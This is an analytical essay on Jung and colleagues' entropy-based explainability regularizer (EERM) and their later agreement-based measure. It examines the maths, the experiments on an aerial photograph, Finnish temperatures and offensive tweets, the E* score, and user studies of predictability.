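An early version of the preprint described the regularizer as the mutual information between the prediction and the user signal, although Jung's formula was already the conditional entropy. Rewarding mutual information, I(ŷ; u) = H(ŷ) − H(ŷ|u), would have ruled out constant predictions, which have zero mutual information with any signal. But it would have been useless in the one-feature case, where it is the same for every nonzero slope.

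If u is a linear function of the features, u = vᵀx, the equations also imply that the learned weights approach αv as λ grows. The vector αv is the user's own view, rescaled to fit the labels as well as possible. The last row of the three-feature table shows this for two users. Someone who attends only to x₃ would get the hypothesis ŷ = x₃ and a risk of 13. This user has no reason to consult the model because they can already foresee every prediction.

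More generally, for predictions with finitely many values,

$$I(\hat y;y\,|\,u)\le H(\hat y\,|\,u).$$

The left side is the information the prediction gives the user about the label beyond what u already provides. The right side is the quantity that EERM reduces. If a user has 1 bit of uncertainty about what a forecast will be, the forecast can give them at most 1 bit of new information about the weather, and if they can always predict the forecast, it gives them none. Some of the uncertainty that EERM removes may be useless to the user, such as uncertainty caused by erratic model behaviour unrelated to the label. But the penalty applies equally to this uncertainty and to the kind that carries useful information.

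Zhang and colleagues answer part of this. They say that λ sets the balance between risk and explainability, and they acknowledge that maximizing explainability raises the risk. They treat the choice of user signals, like the choice of features, as outside the method, so EERM is not supposed to correct a poor signal. This is a reasonable defence of a regularizer, since ridge regression also returns a constant if λ is large enough. But a developer can choose λ for ridge regression by checking which value predicts best on held-out data. For EERM, that check measures only the risk, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy the user should give up for predictability.

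### When a user signal can improve accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that EERM might achieve a lower risk than plain ERM if u is strongly correlated with the label, for instance because the user is a domain expert. Under their equations, this can happen for a given hypothesis space only if EERM's penalty reduces overfitting on finite data, because with unlimited data plain ERM already finds the hypothesis with the lowest risk.

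With little data, the gain can be substantial. Suppose there are 50 data points with 10 features, and each label equals the expert's signal u = vᵀx plus independent noise of variance 1. On fresh labels for the same 50 points, plain ERM has an expected loss of 1.20, of which 0.20 is due to overfitting. EERM reduces the loss to 1.07 with λ = 1, and to 1.02 with a very large λ, which leaves only the scale α to estimate. With 5,000 data points, plain ERM has a loss of 1.002, so EERM can hardly improve on it.

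The tree algorithm is a partial exception, because it also uses u as an input. If u contains information that the features lack, splitting on it can lower the risk even with unlimited data. Adding u to the features of an ordinary decision tree would provide the same information without a penalty for unpredictability.

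## What the experiments showed and how the work was received

Jung and co-authors tried the two methods on an aerial photograph, two years of temperature data and a collection of tweets. In all three cases they computed the user signal from the data instead of collecting it from people, and they did not check whether people could foresee the predictions more easily. The journal version of the EERM paper lists user studies as future work.

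### Pixels in an aerial photograph

The letter's experiment uses a greyscale aerial photograph of Helsinki from the city's online map service. Each data point is a square patch, labelled with the brightness of its central pixel. The features are the brightness values of the pixels in two adjacent rectangles. For the user signal, Jung and Nardelli take the average of these neighbouring values, which they consider a reasonable summary for someone experienced in image processing. The algorithm should then pick the few individual pixels that give this user the most information about the prediction beyond the average.

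The preprint describes this design but includes no results, and refers readers to an online Python notebook. It therefore gives no evidence itself that the algorithm picks good explanations.

The photograph is also an awkward test case. If many neighbouring pixels had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their average would already account for about 90% of each pixel's variance, leaving little for an explanation to add. Strong correlations can also cause the Lasso to select the wrong pixels. This would be easy to check for short explanations, because 40 pixels form only 780 pairs, so a computer could try them all and compare the best pair with the one the Lasso selects.

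### Temperatures at Nuuksio

The first EERM experiment predicts a day's maximum temperature from its minimum, using records from the Nuuksio weather station in Finland for 2020 and 2021. Zhang and colleagues define the user signal as the true maximum plus a random perturbation. In the journal version, the perturbation is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0, 5, 7.5 or 10 degrees. More noise represents a user with less background knowledge.

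For each noise level, they vary the limit η on the conditional entropy and plot the slope and the empirical risk of the resulting line. As the limit tightens, the line flattens and the risk rises from that of plain ERM towards the variance of the maximum temperature, which is the risk of a constant forecast. At any limit tight enough to change the line, the risk is higher for users with noisier signals.

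The experiment illustrates the trade-off formula for one feature but doesn't test it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the means, variances and covariances from the data and insert them into the formula. A line's average squared error on the days used for the estimates depends only on these quantities, so the shape of the curves follows from algebra. Any two years of weather with some correlation between minimum and maximum would produce the same shape.

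An example with round numbers shows what the four users would get. Suppose the minimum and the maximum both have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a correlation of 0.9, so that plain ERM has a mean squared error of 19. Let EERM limit the standard deviation of the forecast, given u, to 3 degrees:

| Noise in the user signal | Slope of the EERM forecast | Squared error of the EERM forecast | Squared error of the user's own best guess |
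|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 23.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 34.6 | 20 |
| 7.5 | 0.43 | 40.9 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 45.1 | 50 |

At this limit, only the user with the noisiest signal gets a forecast more accurate than their own guess. A looser limit would help the others, except the one whose signal has no noise, who already knows the maximum exactly.

With a single feature, EERM's constrained forecast is just the plain forecast shrunk towards the average temperature. Someone who knew both slopes could recover the plain forecast exactly. Halving the slope lowers the conditional entropy by 1 bit, just as restating the forecasts in a unit twice as large would. A user study would be needed to test whether people find a flatter forecast easier to anticipate.

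### A combined score

The journal version also introduces a score, E*, to judge accuracy and explainability together:

$$E^\star=\frac{2\,(1-\tilde L)(1-\tilde H)}{(1-\tilde L)+(1-\tilde H)}.$$

Here L̃ is the empirical risk and H̃ the conditional entropy, both normalized to between 0 and 1. E* is the harmonic mean of 1 − L̃ and 1 − H̃, just as the F1 score in classification is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean is low if either component is low. If one component is 0.9 and the other 0.1, E* is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

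In the weather experiment, E* is low when the model is trained only for accuracy or only for explainability, and highest somewhere in between. The journal version presents this as evidence that both must be considered. But it doesn't specify how the values were normalized, and the usual method would guarantee this result. If the lowest and highest values on each curve become 0 and 1, then plain ERM has H̃ = 1 and the flattest line has L̃ = 1, so E* is zero for both whatever the data.

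The position of the best compromise is also partly arbitrary. For continuous predictions, conditional entropy has no lowest value, since it falls without limit as the line flattens, so someone must decide where the curve stops. With the same weather data, user and normalization, a curve that ends at a tenth of the plain slope gives a top score of 0.47, for a line with a little over a third of the plain slope. A curve that ends at a hundredth of the plain slope gives a top score of 0.35, for a line with about a quarter of the plain slope.

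The journal version suggests that policymakers should prioritize explainability for ordinary people and accuracy for expert researchers. The E* score can't reflect either priority because it weights the two equally.

### Offensive tweets

The third experiment classifies about 25,000 tweets that human raters had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Zhang and colleagues merge the first two categories into "inappropriate". The features measure how often each word occurs in a tweet, adjusted for how common the word is overall. The user signal is 1 if the tweet contains at least one of the five most frequent words in inappropriate tweets, and 0 otherwise. It represents a user who associates hate speech with certain keywords, although the keywords come from the labelled data and not from any user.

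The EERM decision tree is trained on about 90% of the tweets, with a limit of 2 bits, and tested on the rest. It classifies 92.9% of the test tweets correctly. With roughly 2,500 test tweets, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

The natural benchmark for the EERM tree's 92.9% accuracy is a classifier that calls every tweet inappropriate. In the dataset, which comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), raters considered about 6% of tweets hate speech, 77% offensive and 17% neither, by majority vote. This classifier would therefore be right about 83% of the time. The EERM tree reduces the error rate from about 17% to 7%, which is a real improvement, though much less impressive than 92.9% sounds on its own.

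The result is good for such a small decision tree, which checks the user signal and then applies at most two more tests to each tweet. This may work partly because Davidson and colleagues collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, so a few words can carry a lot of information about the label.

The accuracy is less informative about hate speech. Davidson and colleagues built the dataset to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive, and merging the two categories loses that distinction. A classifier could miss every hate-speech tweet and still reach 94% accuracy if it classified every other tweet correctly.

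The experiment also doesn't show what EERM contributes. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for an ordinary tree of the same size, for a deeper tree or for other values of η. They don't report the conditional entropy of the predictions either. The 2-bit limit doesn't restrict that entropy, because a yes/no answer has at most 1 bit. If the tree calls 83% of tweets inappropriate, even a user who knows nothing about a tweet has only 0.66 bits of uncertainty about the tree's answer.

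### From predictability to agreement

Jung has continued to use the idea, but with a different measure. The published version of *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, is a guide for developers who want to meet the European Union's ethics guidelines. It calls a model explainable to a user if the model's predictions align with the user's own, and measures this on a test set of m_t data points:

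$$E^{(u)}(h)=\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D^{(\text{test})}}L'\big((x,u(x)),h(x)\big).$$

The user signal u(x) is now the user's own prediction of the label, and the loss L′ measures how far the model's prediction is from the user's. A small L′ means high explainability. As in EERM, developers can add L′ to the empirical risk with a weight α. They can also compute it only for data points close to a particular case, to see how well the model and the user agree there.

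For linear regression with squared error, this is close to EERM's penalty without the free scale factor, so the model must match u itself, not just a multiple of it. The new measure is easier to compute because it needs no probability distribution. It also no longer gives constant predictions a perfect score for every user. For example, someone who expects 25 degrees in July and −5 in January will disagree with a model that always forecasts 10.

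But agreement differs from predictability. If a doctor knows that a model's risk scores are always ten points above the doctor's own estimates, the doctor can predict every score exactly. Conditional entropy counts this as perfect predictability, whereas the new measure gives an error of ten points for every patient. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* presents its definition as a version of simulatability, yet people can work out the output of a model they think is wrong. The new measure would also give a perfect score to a model that just repeats the user's opinion.

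A similar problem arises with groups. For a panel of experts, the guide suggests comparing the model's prediction with the average of the experts' predictions. If one expert predicts 4 and another predicts 10, the model's prediction is compared with 7, which neither of them predicted.

If L′ is the same as the ordinary loss, developers can also get the effect of the penalty by adding the test points to the training set, with the user's predictions as their labels. The weight α is then the number of added points divided by the number of original ones, so collecting more predictions from users increases their influence unless the team gives each one less weight.

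*Explainable AI for Weather Prediction* (2024), a blog post that cites both the letter and the EERM paper, tries this on 15 days of temperatures from another Finnish weather station. At first, a decision tree and a degree-seven polynomial counterintuitively predict higher maximum temperatures for lower minimums on the coldest days. The post then adds two artificial days for each real one, one with both temperatures a degree higher and one with both a degree lower. After the models are retrained, their plotted predictions rise with the minimum, as a user would expect.

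The post shows only plots and reports no accuracy on other days. The added days are also based on the belief that the maximum changes by about a degree for each degree of the minimum, and they have limited influence far from the data. In the earlier example of three days and a parabola, the same procedure lowers the forecast for a minimum of −10 from 18 degrees to 10.4, which is better but still absurd. The curve still turns upwards below a minimum of about −3.

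Jung also teaches the subject through his textbooks. The federated learning textbook includes the penalty, and the 2022 edition of the machine learning textbook has a chapter on explainable machine learning.

### Citations and responses

Jung and co-authors cite the letter themselves, in both the EERM paper and *Engineering Trustworthy AI*. But there seems to be no independent replication of any of the three experiments, and no sustained critique of either formula. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence in the work's favour, because it may just mean that few people have examined it closely. Replicating the tweet experiment would take little effort, as the data are public and the trees come from scikit-learn, a standard software package.

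### Evidence from users

Research with human participants gives some support to the premise that predictability matters to users. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 20 crowd workers what it means to understand an AI system. Without being prompted, most mentioned being able to predict it. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict an AI system, and some didn't want too much predictability. If a system is too predictable, one wrote, "I wonder what the point of having it is". EERM has the same problem when its penalty is large.

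Schuff and colleagues then developed a questionnaire in which users rate six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", from 1 to 7. In a study with 200 participants, they used it alongside a test of how accurately people predicted the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. They varied whether the program gave explanations and how random its outputs were. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how accurately people predicted it. More randomness made people's predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. People who felt better able to predict the program tended to predict it more accurately, while those who trusted it more tended to do worse.

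These findings matter for how to evaluate both methods, but they don't refute the letter's formula. The formula concerns how much an explanation reveals about the prediction it accompanies, whereas tests of this kind usually measure whether people can predict the system's behaviour in new cases. If Jung and co-authors ran a user study and only asked participants whether the model felt predictable, they could mistake a failure for a success. They would need to have participants predict the model's outputs, then compare those predictions with the real outputs.

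Guo and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether people make better decisions with them, rather than by whether people can predict a model's output, which they treat as a proxy. They cite a large meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

Their method starts from a specific decision, such as whether to perform a biopsy. In their example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not performing one scores 0.5. Using data from real patients, they estimate that an ideal decision-maker who makes full use of the patient's information would score about 0.12 higher on average than one who ignores it. An explanation could add at most this much for someone who would otherwise ignore the information. They then estimate how much of this gain doctors achieve unaided, and measure how decisions change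 when people receive the explanation.

By this standard, a test of EERM would compare the decisions people make using the plain model with those they make using the more predictable one. People could easily make better decisions with the plain model, since a risk score that doctors can always predict gives them no new information.
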